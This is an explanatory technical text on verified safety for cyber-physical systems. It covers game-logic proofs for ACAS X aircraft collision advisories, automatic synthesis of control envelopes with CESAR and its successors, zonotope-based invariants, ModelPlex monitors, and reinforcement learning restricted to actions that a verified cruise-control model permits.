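The ownship's pilot controls only the acceleration a_o. The opponent controls the intruder's acceleration, the length of each stretch of motion and the number of repetitions. The inner loop lets the intruder change its acceleration any number of times before the ownship can respond, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

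The opponent also picks the advisory, so the theorem shows that every advisory passing the test L is safe. If the ownship picked it, the theorem would show only that at least one such advisory is safe.

Now v is the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and v_lo is also a relative speed. For a climb advisory, the winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at a_lo + c until the ownship is climbing faster than the intruder by v_lo, and then to accelerate at c. The intruder can cancel at most c of this acceleration, so the relative acceleration is at least a_lo in the first phase and never negative in the second. Relative to the intruder, the ownship therefore stays on or above the same slowest path as before, and the formula for the safe region L does not change. This strategy requires a more demanding response from the pilot and a_max ≥ a_lo + c. Some such bound is unavoidable,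 since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile intruder.

| Game | What the intruder may do | How long an advisory must stay safe | Tactic steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fly straight | for ever | 163 | 18 s |
| 2 | accelerate vertically | for ever | 196 | 35 s |
| 3 | vary the closing speed | for ever | 242 | 35 s |
| 4 | fly straight | for a time ε | 540 | 112 s |
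| 5 | accelerate vertically | for a time ε | 724 | 319 s |
| 6 | fly straight | for ε, then a new advisory | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| 7 | accelerate vertically | for ε, then a new advisory | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Game 7 has a shorter proof than game 6 because the researchers had learned from the earlier proof how to limit the number of cases.

### A climb that stops being safe

In the earlier example, the ownship is descending at 20 ft/s when ACAS X advises a climb at 25 ft/s. The pilot immediately accelerates upward at 8 ft/s², and the aircraft close at 500 ft/s. This time the intruder is 6,000 ft away at exactly the same height. If the intruder flies level, it comes within 500 ft horizontally after 11 seconds. The ownship is then 148 ft above it, so the advisory is safe.

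If the intruder's pilot also climbs, accelerating upward at a gentle 2 ft/s², then after 11 seconds the intruder has risen 121 ft and the ownship is only 27 ft above it. This is a near mid-air collision, even though both pilots tried to get out of the way and the ownship's pilot followed the advisory.

The winning strategy of game 2 prevents this. The pilot accelerates at 10 ft/s² until the ownship is climbing 25 ft/s faster than the intruder, then at 2 ft/s². After 11 seconds the separation is 148 ft again, but the ownship is by then climbing at about 2,800 feet per minute rather than the 1,500 in the advisory.

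The next table gives the height, relative to the ownship's starting point, that the intruder must start below. In the two right-hand columns, the intruder may accelerate at up to 2 ft/s², and the ownship's pilot never uses more than 8 ft/s².

| Distance | Intruder flies level | Ownship settles at 25 ft/s | Ownship stays 25 ft/s faster than the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | −125 ft | −133 ft | −133 ft |
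| 3,000 ft | −100 ft | −125 ft | −125 ft |
| 6,000 ft | 48 ft | −73 ft | 6 ft |
| 10,000 ft | 248 ft | −143 ft | 206 ft |

Against a level intruder, more distance makes the climb safer. If the intruder manoeuvres and the ownship settles at a fixed climb rate, then beyond some distance the climb becomes less safe, because a distant intruder has more time to build up speed. Most of the safe region is restored if the ownship matches the intruder's changes. If it responded at 10 ft/s² instead of 8, the last column would equal the first.

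Real advisories name a fixed climb rate. In the model, the system converts the relative speed into such a rate using the intruder's velocity at the moment of the advisory. A pilot who reaches that rate and holds it is flying the middle case, which the theorem does not cover. To follow the strategy, the pilot would need a display of the relative vertical speed or continually updated advisories.

### Changes of closing speed and temporary advisories

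In game 3 the intruder keeps its vertical speed but can change the closing speed any number of times, between zero and a maximum. It cannot turn round and chase the ownship. The safe region shrinks because the advisory has to work for every possible arrival time. If an intruder 6,000 ft away could raise the closing speed from 500 to 700 ft/s, it would arrive after 7.9 seconds instead of 11. To be safe, it would then have to start at least 30 ft below the ownship, instead of at most 48 ft above.

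In this game, an advisory not to descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute is never safe for an unlimited time against a level intruder. The pilot may comply by descending steadily at that rate, and if the intruder closes slowly enough, the ownship will have descended to the intruder's altitude by the time they meet.

Games 6 and 7 return to safeable advisories, which have to hold only until a correction takes effect. The earlier safeability theorem did not establish whether a suitable correction would exist at the end of that period. Cleaveland and colleagues define the region to require that one exists, and they prove that the region is a loop invariant. However, the definition allows a correction to any vertical speed, so the correction may not be one of the 16 advisories that ACAS X can issue.

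Both games also need an upper limit a_up on the ownship's acceleration, with a_up > a_lo + 2c, where c is the limit on the intruder's acceleration. With the usual values a_up = g/2 and a_lo = g/4, c must be below g/8. ACAS X assumes that pilots accelerate at g/4 or more when they follow an advisory, so with these values the theorem does not cover an intruder that is following its own ACAS X advisory.

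Games 5 and 7 contain an additional step in which the ownship estimates a bound on the intruder's acceleration. The intruder loses if its acceleration fails a test against this estimate. This leaves a loophole in the formula, because an ownship that estimates zero wins immediately: no acceleration passes the test, and the aircraft never move. The published proof does not use this loophole. Its strategy sets the estimate to c and so covers every intruder acceleration below c, but a reader cannot learn this from the truth of the formula alone.

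### How hostile should the other pilot be?

Platzer distinguishes true competition, as between football teams, from analytic competition, in which the analyst assumes interference because the other side's intentions are unknown. Treating the intruder as an opponent is analytic competition, since no intruder pilot wants a collision. The advantage is that the guarantee does not depend on what the other pilot believes, sees or has agreed to. It would hold even if the pilot followed a controller's mistaken instruction, as long as the manoeuvre stayed within c.

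But the guarantee cannot protect both aircraft in the same way. A pilot who follows the winning strategy accelerates at a_lo + c, but the strategy allows for only c from the other aircraft. If both pilots follow such strategies, at least one must exceed the bound the other relies on. This is harmless when one climbs and the other descends, but when both climb, at least one of the two proofs no longer applies.

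Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, argue that assuming a purely hostile opponent gives results that are safe but needlessly conservative. Their logic gives each player a separate goal, and the goals may overlap. Players never lose on purpose, and when several moves let them win, they pick one that also helps the other player. In the worked example, two aircraft are on the ground, one short of orange juice and the other of tomato juice, and each crew can fill only the other's tank. Neither crew can be sure of getting its juice if the other is assumed to be hostile, but both get it under the new logic.

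Butte and Platzer prove that a player wins such a game exactly when the player could win against a hostile opponent or the two players together could reach both goals. For two aircraft at the same height, the second condition is easy to meet, because one can climb while the other descends. But either aircraft could be the one to climb, so pilots who decide at the same moment may both do so. The logic avoids this problem by assuming that the players take turns and see each other's moves. Real pilots need a message or a fixed rule instead. Butte and Platzer also warn of accidents in which each side expects the other to give way.

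TCAS supplied such a rule at Überlingen by telling one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The rule failed because one crew followed a conflicting instruction instead. In FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol says that TCAS advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Following that principle would have settled the conflict.

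The controller was in effect a third player. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) covers games in which any of three players may form coalitions. To find out whether a coalition can succeed, one treats its members as a single player and everyone else as the opponent, so every formula of the new logic translates into the two-player logic. Neither of these newer logics has yet been tried on a full model of aircraft collision avoidance.

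### What the proof leaves to the pilots

The older theorem covered every pilot who complied with the advisory, however slowly. The game theorems establish that a winning response exists, but the pilot has to find it. Cleaveland and colleagues devised the strategies by hand during the proofs, though algorithms can compute such strategies for some models.

The strategies for games 5 and 7 also require perfect timing. The pilot does not accelerate while the relative climb rate is in the advised range, and must react at the exact instant when the intruder's manoeuvre is about to push the rate out of that range. None of the seven games includes the reaction delay that ACAS X allows for. In the example above, the ownship would sink another 100 ft during a five-second delay, as much as the full vertical separation that the advisory is meant to secure.

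The games assume that positions and velocities are known exactly, that there is only one intruder, and that the ownship does not turn. No game lets the intruder vary both its vertical acceleration and its closing speed, and the safeable games keep the closing speed constant. Cleaveland and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table, so their work does not show how much of the table's advice would still be safe against an intruder that manoeuvres.

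## Computing the permitted actions automatically

The researchers who verified the cruise controls and the ACAS X advisories worked out the safety conditions by hand and used the theorem prover only to check them. Finding the conditions is usually harder than checking them. An engineer can write down the physics, the available actions and the safety requirement, but the first guess at when each action is safe tends to be wrong. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that automates this step. The tool takes a hybrid program with blanks where the conditions belong and produces a formula for each blank.

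### Filling in the blanks

The running example comes from the European Train Control System. A train at position p with speed v must stay short of e, the end of the track assigned to it. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller chooses between them at least once every T seconds.

```
Init   ≡  A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, v ≥ 0, [blank I]
ctrl   ≡  (?[blank G₁]; a := A)  ∪  (?[blank G₂]; a := −B)
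plant  ≡  t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
Safe   ≡  e − p > 0
```

I describes the states that the envelope covers, and each guard Gᵢ specifies when the train may use one action. A solution has to satisfy two conditions. First, I, together with the fixed assumptions, must be a loop invariant that proves `Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe`. Second, at least one guard must hold in every state that I covers, so that the controller always has a permitted action. The 2016 theorem on safeable ACAS X advisories did not establish this.

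Finding some solution is trivial, because an envelope that covers no states at all satisfies both conditions. The difficulty lies in finding a permissive one. Kabra and colleagues define a solution (I′, G′) as at least as permissive as (I, G) if

- I implies I′, and
- either I′ covers states that I does not, or each guard Gᵢ implies G′ᵢ in every state of I.

The size of the covered region therefore takes priority over the freedom of action within it. An envelope that permits only braking ranks above one that also permits acceleration if it covers slightly more states. This oddity does not affect which solution ranks first, because the best solution has both the largest region and the weakest safe guards.

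Permissiveness is a familiar aim in the control of discrete systems. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* that it normally refers to one fixed plant. Their method instead computes one controller for all plants and attaches to each output a condition on what the plant will do next.

### The ideal envelope as a game

Differential game logic can describe the most permissive solution exactly. The controller picks an action in each round, and an opponent picks the length of every cycle and the number of rounds:

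`I_ideal ≡ [((a := A ∪ a := −B)ᵈ; plant)*] Safe`

This formula is true in exactly those states from which a perfect controller can stay safe forever. An action is permitted if one cycle of it always ends in such a state, so the guard for accelerating is `[a := A; plant] I_ideal`. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is more permissive.

A train cannot use this envelope directly, because its computer would have to solve a game of unlimited length before every decision. The computer needs formulas that contain only arithmetic and comparisons, and for some problems no such formula describes the ideal envelope. Working through the loop round by round may never finish, and the solution of a differential equation may involve functions that real arithmetic cannot express.

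### A fallback that never changes

CESAR approximates the ideal region from inside by giving the controller fewer strategies. If the controller can win when limited to some of its strategies, it can also win when all of them are available, so every state found this way is in the ideal region.

At first, the controller may pick one action and must then keep it for ever. The loop disappears, because setting the brakes again every cycle has the same effect as setting them once and leaving them on. (This holds only for actions that change nothing when repeated. Assigning a := −B qualifies, but reducing a by 1 does not.) For the train, CESAR solves the differential equation for braking and obtains

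`∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ v/B → p + vt − Bt²/2 < e)`

Quantifier elimination, an algorithm that replaces such a statement with an equivalent one without "for all", removes t. The result is the region that the envelope covers:

I ≡ e − p > v²/(2B)

The train may accelerate if it will still be in this region after a full cycle:

G₁ ≡ e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The guard for braking is "true". These conditions are essentially the ones that people had found by hand for the stop line, and CESAR produces them in 14 seconds.

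An envelope is at best the most permissive one for the actions in the model. Consider a train travelling at 40 m/s that can accelerate at A = 0.5 m/s² and brake at B = 0.8 m/s², with a control cycle of T = 2 s. It needs 1,000 m to stop. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 81 m and reaches 41 m/s, from which it needs another 1,051 m to stop, so it may accelerate only with more than about 1,132 m left. Below that distance it has to brake, because the engineer listed only accelerating and braking as actions. If the engineer had also listed coasting, the train could coast with more than 1,080 m left.

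Proving that the region is ideal requires showing that the opponent can force an accident from every state outside it. Kabra and colleagues compare two copies of the train, one that always brakes and one that may do anything. If the braking copy starts at least as far from danger as the other copy and always stays at least as far, no other action can save a train that braking cannot.

The best fallback can depend on the state. In another example, a sled slides towards a wall and can swerve left or right at the same speed as it moves forward. If the wall is 20 m wide and the sled is 7 m in front of it and 4 m left of its centre, the left edge is 6 m to the side and the right edge is 14 m, so the sled can avoid the wall only by swerving left. CESAR handles this case without further refinement because the controller may pick a different permanent action in each state.

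### Changing the fallback a limited number of times

Some systems are safe only if the controller changes its action along the way. One example is a robot in a horizontal corridor that leads to a dead end on the left. Before the dead end, a second corridor branches off downwards and never ends. The robot moves at a constant speed V and can go only left or down. If it must pick one direction and keep it, it is safe only if it is already in line with the downward corridor. If it is further right, it has to go left and then turn down.

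CESAR therefore enlarges the region step by step. It starts with I₀, the states from which one permanent action keeps the system safe, and adds the states from which the controller can safely reach I₀ by holding an action for a while. This gives I₁, and repeating the step gives I₂. When a step adds no states, allowing more switches would not add any.

The controller may plan to turn after θ seconds but get its next chance to act up to T seconds later, and in that time the robot can travel a distance VT. If the downward corridor is 2 m wide, V is 1.5 m/s and T is 1 s, the robot gets at least one chance to turn while it is in front of the opening. If T is 1.5 s, it may pass the whole opening between two decisions. The formula that CESAR finds therefore covers the horizontal corridor only if VT is less than the width of the opening. Between the opening and the dead end, no action can keep the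 robot safe.

### Results, and what simplification contributes

| Example | Task | Synthesis | Check in KeYmaera X | Most permissive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | stop within the assigned track | 14 s | 9 s | yes |
| Sled | swerve round a wall | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Intersection | cross before the light turns red, or stop in front | 49 s | 44 s | yes |
| Parachute | keep the speed of a fall below a limit | 46 s | 8 s | no |
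| Curvebot | steer round an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | no |
| Coolant | absorb enough heat without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | yes |
| Corridor | turn off before a dead end | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Power station | store and deliver enough energy in time | 26 s | 17 s | yes |

KeYmaera X proved all eight envelopes safe, so nobody has to trust CESAR's code. The synthesis was automatic, but Kabra and colleagues did the tests for the last column by hand.

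Quantifier elimination has doubly exponential complexity and accounts for most of the computation, so CESAR simplifies formulas at every stage instead of only at the end. For Curvebot, the unsimplified formula for the covered region is several lines long but means only that the robot is not already at the obstacle. This example takes 26 seconds with early simplification and had not finished after 20 minutes without it.

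The parachute and Curvebot examples have equations of motion whose solutions lie outside real arithmetic. For these, CESAR uses differential invariants, which can miss safe states. Suppose an open parachute slows any fall towards 5 m/s and the limit is 7 m/s. A person falling at 6 m/s could safely open the parachute, because the speed would only drop, but the computed guard permits opening it only at 5 m/s or less.

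### Subvalue maps

CESAR handles only problems in which the controller chooses from a finite list of actions at least once every T seconds, faces no opponent that makes its own choices, and has safety as its only requirement. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any game that differential game logic can express.

Their central idea is the subvalue map, which assigns a formula to every part of a program, from the whole loop down to a single assignment. The formula describes states from which the controller can still win when that part is about to run. It may leave out some winning states, hence "sub". For the train, a subvalue map looks like this:

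| Part about to run | Formula |
|---|---|
| the loop | e − p > v²/(2B) |
| the choice of action | e − p > v²/(2B) |
| the branch that accelerates | e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) |
| the branch that brakes | e − p > v²/(2B) |
| the motion | after any time up to T at acceleration a, the train can still stop before e |
| nothing (the end) | e − p > 0 |

The controller reads the map as an envelope by entering only branches whose formula holds. However, a map can be correct in every entry and still leave the controller with no permitted action. If someone replaced the formula for braking with "false", each formula would still describe only winning states, but a train 1,050 m from the end at 40 m/s could neither accelerate nor brake. The researchers therefore require the entries to fit together, and they check this along the structure of the program:

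- Where the controller chooses between two branches, the formula for the choice must imply that at least one branch formula holds. Where the opponent chooses, it must imply both.
- In a sequence, the formula for the later part becomes the goal of the earlier part.
- For a loop that the opponent may repeat, the loop formula must be a loop invariant that implies the goal and the formula for the loop's body.
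- For a loop that the controller may repeat, the formula must guarantee a way out after finitely many rounds, using only permitted actions.

An example shows why the controller's own loops need the stricter rule. A controller may add 1 to x or subtract 1 from it any number of times, and must end with x ≥ 0. From x = −1 it can win by adding once, but if the map forbids adding, it keeps subtracting forever.

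The definition of permissiveness also has to change, so that it compares two maps only in states that the controller can reach while following the map that is supposed to be less permissive. If the definition compared all entries, a map that forbids the controller to start but permits everything afterwards would seem permissive in most of them. Under the new definition, a most permissive map always exists. Its entries are again game formulas, and no algorithm can evaluate all of those, so the tool searches for maps made of polynomial comparisons, which a computer can check quickly.

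The tool works backwards from the goal. When it reaches a loop, it generates a candidate invariant, often by replacing the loop with a simpler game that is harder for the controller. It then computes the formulas for the loop's body and checks the candidate against them. A bad candidate slows the computation or makes the result less permissive, but it cannot make the result unsafe.

| New example | What CESAR cannot express or solve | Time |
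|---|---|---|
| Train that reacts to events | the controller decides how long each stretch of motion lasts | 23 s |
| Endless track | the vehicle must change direction for ever | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | the damping can be any non-negative number | 168 s |
| Highway driving | the car ahead is an opponent | 91 s |
| Robot with a target | the robot must reach a region as well as stay safe | 21 s |

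The last example shows that a computed envelope can include a goal if the engineer writes one into the game. On CESAR's eight problems, the new tool took between 12 and 311 seconds, about as long as CESAR took on the same computer. It also solved 17 of 25 problems in which a quadcopter must fly past obstacles to a target, and ran out of time on the other eight. An older tool, NYCS, solved all 25, but it needs a number for every parameter, whereas the new tool can keep B or T as symbols.

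The highway example is based on the 2011 cruise control, but its envelope covers only states in which the follower is behind the leader and no faster than it. Under the 2011 condition, with all braking rates set to 8 m/s², a follower at 31 m/s behind a leader at 30 m/s is safe at any gap above 3.8 m. The new envelope excludes this follower even at a gap of 500 m.

The envelope is narrow because of the model, not the synthesis. The model as Kabra and colleagues list it doesn't require speeds to stay at or above zero, so a leader that keeps braking eventually drives backwards. The follower can brake almost exactly as hard but cannot reliably cancel an initial difference in speed, so the cars eventually collide. For that model, the narrow envelope is the most permissive one. A person deriving the condition by hand would probably have noticed that the leader could reverse.

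### Computing with zonotopes, proving with logic

Both of these tools manipulate formulas, which becomes very computationally intensive as the number of variables grows. Hellwig and colleagues' zonotope pipeline avoids this by using numerical software for the search.

The numerical half searches for a robust control invariant set, in effect a loop invariant for one control cycle. The system may leave the set during the cycle if it stays safe and returns by the end. Every permitted input must also be within the actuators' limits. The software represents the set as a zonotope, which contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Two such vectors in a plane give a parallelogram. An optimiser then searches for the largest-volume zonotope that meets these conditions. Volume is a proxy for permissiveness, and a larger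 set of another shape may exist.

The logical half supplies what the floating-point computation lacks:

- A derived proof rule extends the guarantee from one cycle to unlimited time.
- A Taylor model, which is a polynomial with proved error bounds, encloses the motion during the cycle.
- A witness shows that one zonotope lies inside another. The witness is a matrix and a vector that express the inner zonotope in terms of the outer one. Finding it takes a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, while checking it takes only multiplication and comparison. The proof rule tolerates a small rounding error in exchange for a stricter bound on the witness.

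The witness matters because realistic envelopes involve ten to twenty vectors, too many for quantifier elimination. Hellwig and colleagues class many set-propagation methods, a family that includes zonotope methods, as polynomial in the number of state variables. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which compute safe regions by solving a partial differential equation, scale exponentially. For example, a grid with 100 points along each axis needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

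So far the evidence for the whole pipeline is thin. The two case studies, a point mass and a jet engine, each have two state variables and one input, and the paper gives no running times. The researchers checked the final containment by looking at a plot, although they could have proved it with their witness rule. For the point mass, the proved error in speed grows by only a millionth of a metre per second each second. The disturbance in the model can change the speed 100,000 times as fast, so the certified enclosure describes only undisturbed motion.

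Numerical software also needs a value for every parameter. CESAR's formula for the train holds for all values of A, B and T, but a zonotope computed for one train must be recomputed for a train with weaker brakes.

### What a wider envelope is worth

A more permissive envelope gives the controller more room to pursue speed, comfort or fuel economy. For example, adding coasting to the model lets the train at 40 m/s coast at 1,100 m instead of braking fully. The gain depends on how often the vehicle is in the added states. None of the definitions of permissiveness accounts for this frequency, so an envelope can rank higher because of states that no train visits.

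A most permissive envelope leaves no margin for error. Suppose the train accelerates with 1,132 m left, the shortest distance at which the guard permits it, and its brakes then turn out to be 5% weaker than the model assumes. It passes the end of its track by about 55 m. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped 79 m short even with the weaker brakes. The train also overshoots, by 67 m, if its brakes are as strong as the model assumes but the computer's cycle lasts three seconds instead of two. A policy optimized for early arrival will accelerate whenever the guard permits it, so it will often bring the train to the states where such errors matter.

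As with the stop sign, a fixed margin does not solve this, because brakes that are 5% too weak cause an overshoot of 55 m at 40 m/s but only 15 m at 20 m/s. It is better to account for the uncertainty in the parameters. With B set to 0.7 m/s², the guard at 40 m/s rises to 1,282 m, and the envelope is the most permissive one that is safe for every train whose brakes deliver at least 0.7 m/s².

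## Reinforcement learning inside a verified cruise control model

A control envelope usually permits several actions in each state, so a controller needs a way to choose among them. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer used a learning algorithm to make this choice. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, lets the algorithm learn by trial and error which actions are useful, but restricts it to actions that the verified model permits and that have therefore been proved safe.

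### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It searches for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that earns the highest total reward in the long run.

Q-learning does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. When the agent has taken a in s, received the reward r and arrived in a new state s′, it corrects the entry:

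Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number η sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an old entry of 4, a reward of 1 and a best next entry of 5 give a new entry of 4 + 0.5 · (5.5 − 4) = 4.75.

Q-learning needs no model of the system, but the agent learns that an action is dangerous only by trying it. It can earn a good total reward and still take dangerous actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent in a grid world where it can slip into lava. Without protection, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. An agent that could choose only among sufficiently safe actions earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times.

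### How ModelPlex derives monitors from a model

An onboard computer has to determine in every control cycle which actions the model permits, so that it can withhold the rest. It also has to detect when the car stops behaving like the model, because the proof then no longer applies. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that derives both checks from the hybrid program and proves them correct.

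Fulton and Platzer illustrate it with a car that can accelerate at A or keep its speed:

`((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})*`

The car's position is p and its speed is v. The safety property is that a car that starts with v ≥ 0 never rolls backwards.

The controller monitor is a formula that says whether a chosen action is one the model permits. It compares the values before the decision with the values after it, which carry a plus sign:

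`(a⁺ = A ∨ a⁺ = 0) ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p`

The controller may set the acceleration to A or to 0. It may not set the speed or the position, which change only as the car moves. If A is 2 m/s² and the controller sets 1 m/s², the monitor evaluates to false. The model does not include that acceleration, so the proof does not cover it, even though it would not make the car roll backwards.

The model monitor is a formula that says whether the observed motion agrees with the model. If t is the time that has passed, it is

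`t ≥ 0 ∧ ( (a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v + At ∧ p⁺ = p + vt + At²/2)  ∨  (a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p + vt) )`

A car travelling at 10 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second should reach 12 m/s and cover 11 m. If ice on the road limits it to 11 m/s and it covers only 10.5 m, no run of the model matches what happened, so the monitor evaluates to false.

ModelPlex derives both formulas from a diamond formula, which for the controller is

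`⟨a := A ∪ a := 0⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ p = p⁺)`

This means that some run of the controller leads from the old values to the new ones. One such run is enough, because the monitor only has to check that the observation is possible in the model. The prover then eliminates the program step by step, replacing each choice with "or", each test with a condition that must hold, and each differential equation with its solution. All the computationally intensive reasoning happens before the car drives, so the on-board computer only has to insert numbers.

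Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the safety property itself would detect a violation too late to prevent it. Monitoring the loop invariant has the same weakness, because a car that coasts too close to the stop line breaks the invariant only when it can no longer stop in time. The controller monitor contains the model's test for coasting, so it rejects the decision to coast before the car moves.

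The model monitor can report a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each motion whether a disturbance of limited size could make the next state unsafe. Justified Speculative Control uses only the controller and model monitors.

### The algorithm line by line

In the listing below, A is the full set of actions, E is the environment (a simulator or a real car), CM is the controller monitor and MM is the model monitor.

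```
1   prev := start;  curr := start;  last := none
2   while curr is not a final state:
3       if MM(prev, last, curr):
4           u := choose({a ∈ A | CM(a, curr)})
5       else:
6           u := choose(A)
7       prev := curr
8       curr := E(u, prev)
9       last := u
10      update(prev, u, curr)
```

Line 1 sets the previous and the current state to the starting state. Nothing has moved yet, so the model monitor is true. Line 2 repeats the remaining lines until the trial ends.

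Line 3 checks whether the last movement is consistent with the model. If it is, line 4 keeps the actions that the controller monitor accepts and lets the agent choose among them. The agent may take the one with the highest entry in its table or try another at random.

If the last movement does not fit the model, line 6 lets the agent take any action. This is the speculation in the method's name. Fulton and Platzer argue that it is justified because an action that is safe in the model may still cause a crash when the model is wrong. When ModelPlex detects a violation, it instead switches to a fallback action that has been proved safe, on the assumption that the real system deviates from the model only by a limited amount.

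Lines 7 and 8 carry out the action and observe the result, line 9 stores the action, and line 10 lets the agent learn from the step. In Q-learning, line 10 corrects one table entry. Any other learning algorithm can replace Q-learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how `choose` and `update` work.

The published listing omits line 9. As printed, the algorithm would compare every movement with an action that does nothing and could lift the restriction while the model was still correct. The formal definition in the same paper uses the most recent action, so the omission looks like a mistake.

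Line 4 also assumes that at least one action passes the controller monitor. In the formal definition, the learning process ends if none does, but a real car would keep moving. The engineer therefore needs an envelope that always permits at least one action, which is one of the two conditions that the CESAR tool imposes on its solutions.

### The safety theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to environments that the model describes accurately. Write u(s) for the state just after the controller has set action u and before anything has moved, and ⟦α⟧ for the set of all pairs of states that a run of α connects. Then {ctrl; plant}* accurately models the environment E if, for every state s and every action u,

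`(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl⟧  implies  (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦plant⟧`

The condition requires that whenever the controller part of the model permits an action, the plant part allows the real motion that follows. The model doesn't have to be right about the motion that follows actions it forbids.

If `init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe` has a proof, the model is accurate in this sense, and learning starts in a state that satisfies `init`, then every state the agent reaches satisfies `safe`, from the first random attempt onwards.

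The argument uses the loop invariant J from the original proof. Init implies J, so J holds at the start. Suppose J holds in the agent's current state. Every movement so far has fit the model, so the agent had to choose its action in line 4, and ctrl permits that action. Because the model is accurate, plant allows the motion that follows. The agent has therefore completed one run of ctrl and plant, and the original proof showed that every such run preserves J. J implies safe, so the new state is safe, and the same argument applies to the next step.

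The theorem covers the states reached during learning. Fulton and Platzer extend it to a policy extracted after training, provided there is a known safe policy to fall back on.

The argument that the agent has to choose in line 4 requires the model monitor to be true whenever the model is right. ModelPlex guarantees the converse, that the model is right about a movement whenever the monitor is true. If the prover had to strengthen a formula, the monitor may raise false alarms. In a system that responds to alarms by braking, a false alarm makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but in Justified Speculative Control it lifts the restriction on the agent in a state where the restriction was correct. The cruise control avoids this problem because its equations have exact solutions and its simulator has no measurement noise. A real sensor would almost never satisfy an exact equation such as v⁺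 = v + At, so Mitsch and Platzer recommend that monitors allow some slack.

### The cruise control in the experiment

Fulton and Platzer based their simulator on the 2011 cruise control model but simplified it to the gap g between two cars and the rate w at which the gap grows. When w is negative, the follower is catching up.

```
Init   ≡  A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, g ≥ 0, g ≥ w²/(2A)
ctrl   ≡  (acc := A)
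       ∪  (?(g + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/(2A)); acc := −B)
       ∪  (?(w = 0); acc := 0)
plant  ≡  c := 0; {g′ = w, w′ = acc, c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T}
Safe   ≡  g ≥ 0
```

The follower drops back with acceleration A and closes in with acceleration B. It may always drop back. It may close in only if, after doing so for a full cycle of length T, it could still drop back in time to avoid a collision. With A = B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s and a closing speed of 4 m/s, this requires a gap of at least 14 m. The follower may hold the relative speed constant only when that speed is zero.

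The printed model leaves out the reset `c := 0`. Without it, the cars could move for at most T seconds in total, so the proof would cover only that period.

The simplification also removes the greatest danger in the 2011 model, sudden braking by the leader. The follower sets the relative acceleration directly, so the theorem rules out collisions caused by the agent's own mistakes but not those caused by a leader that stops suddenly.

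### No crashes, but little useful driving

Fulton and Platzer trained two agents by Q-learning, one inside the verified model and one without restrictions. They ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding states from which even full braking could not prevent a crash. A run counted as steady if the follower neither hit the leader nor lost track of it.

| Training steps | Constrained: crash | Constrained: fell behind | Constrained: steady | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: fell behind | Ordinary: steady |
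|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The zeros are what the theorem predicts. Ordinary Q-learning still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps.

The results are much weaker on usefulness. Fulton and Platzer's table shows that after 100,000 steps, the constrained agent fell behind from 12,375 starting states, more than five times as many as the ordinary agent. This contradicts their written claim that it fell behind significantly less often. A policy that always drops back would also never crash, but it would lose the leader every time. The constrained agent did better than that from only 473 of the 12,848 starting states, meeting the driving goal in 3.7% of its runs.

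They also conclude that the constrained agent learns more efficiently. It had more steady runs at every stage, 473 against 72 at the end, but the ordinary agent crashed so often that few of its runs could have been steady. Of the ordinary agent's 2,356 runs without a crash, 3.1% were steady, close to the constrained agent's 3.7%. After 10,000 steps, the ordinary agent led on this measure, 4.0% to 2.4%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of runs began in different states, but it suggests that the restriction mostly made the agent fall behind instead of crashing and did little to teach it to follow the car ahead.

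Too little training may explain part of this. With three actions, a table for 12,848 states has more than 38,000 entries. If a training step is a single decision, 100,000 steps update each entry fewer than three times on average. The paper also does not state the reward, so a reader can't tell how strongly it discouraged falling behind. The proof does not depend on the reward or on how well the agent is trained.

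### When the cars jump closer together

In a second experiment, the simulator violated the assumption behind the theorem by moving the cars, with a probability of 5%, two units closer together than the model predicted. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the constrained agent crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states respectively, while the ordinary agent crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

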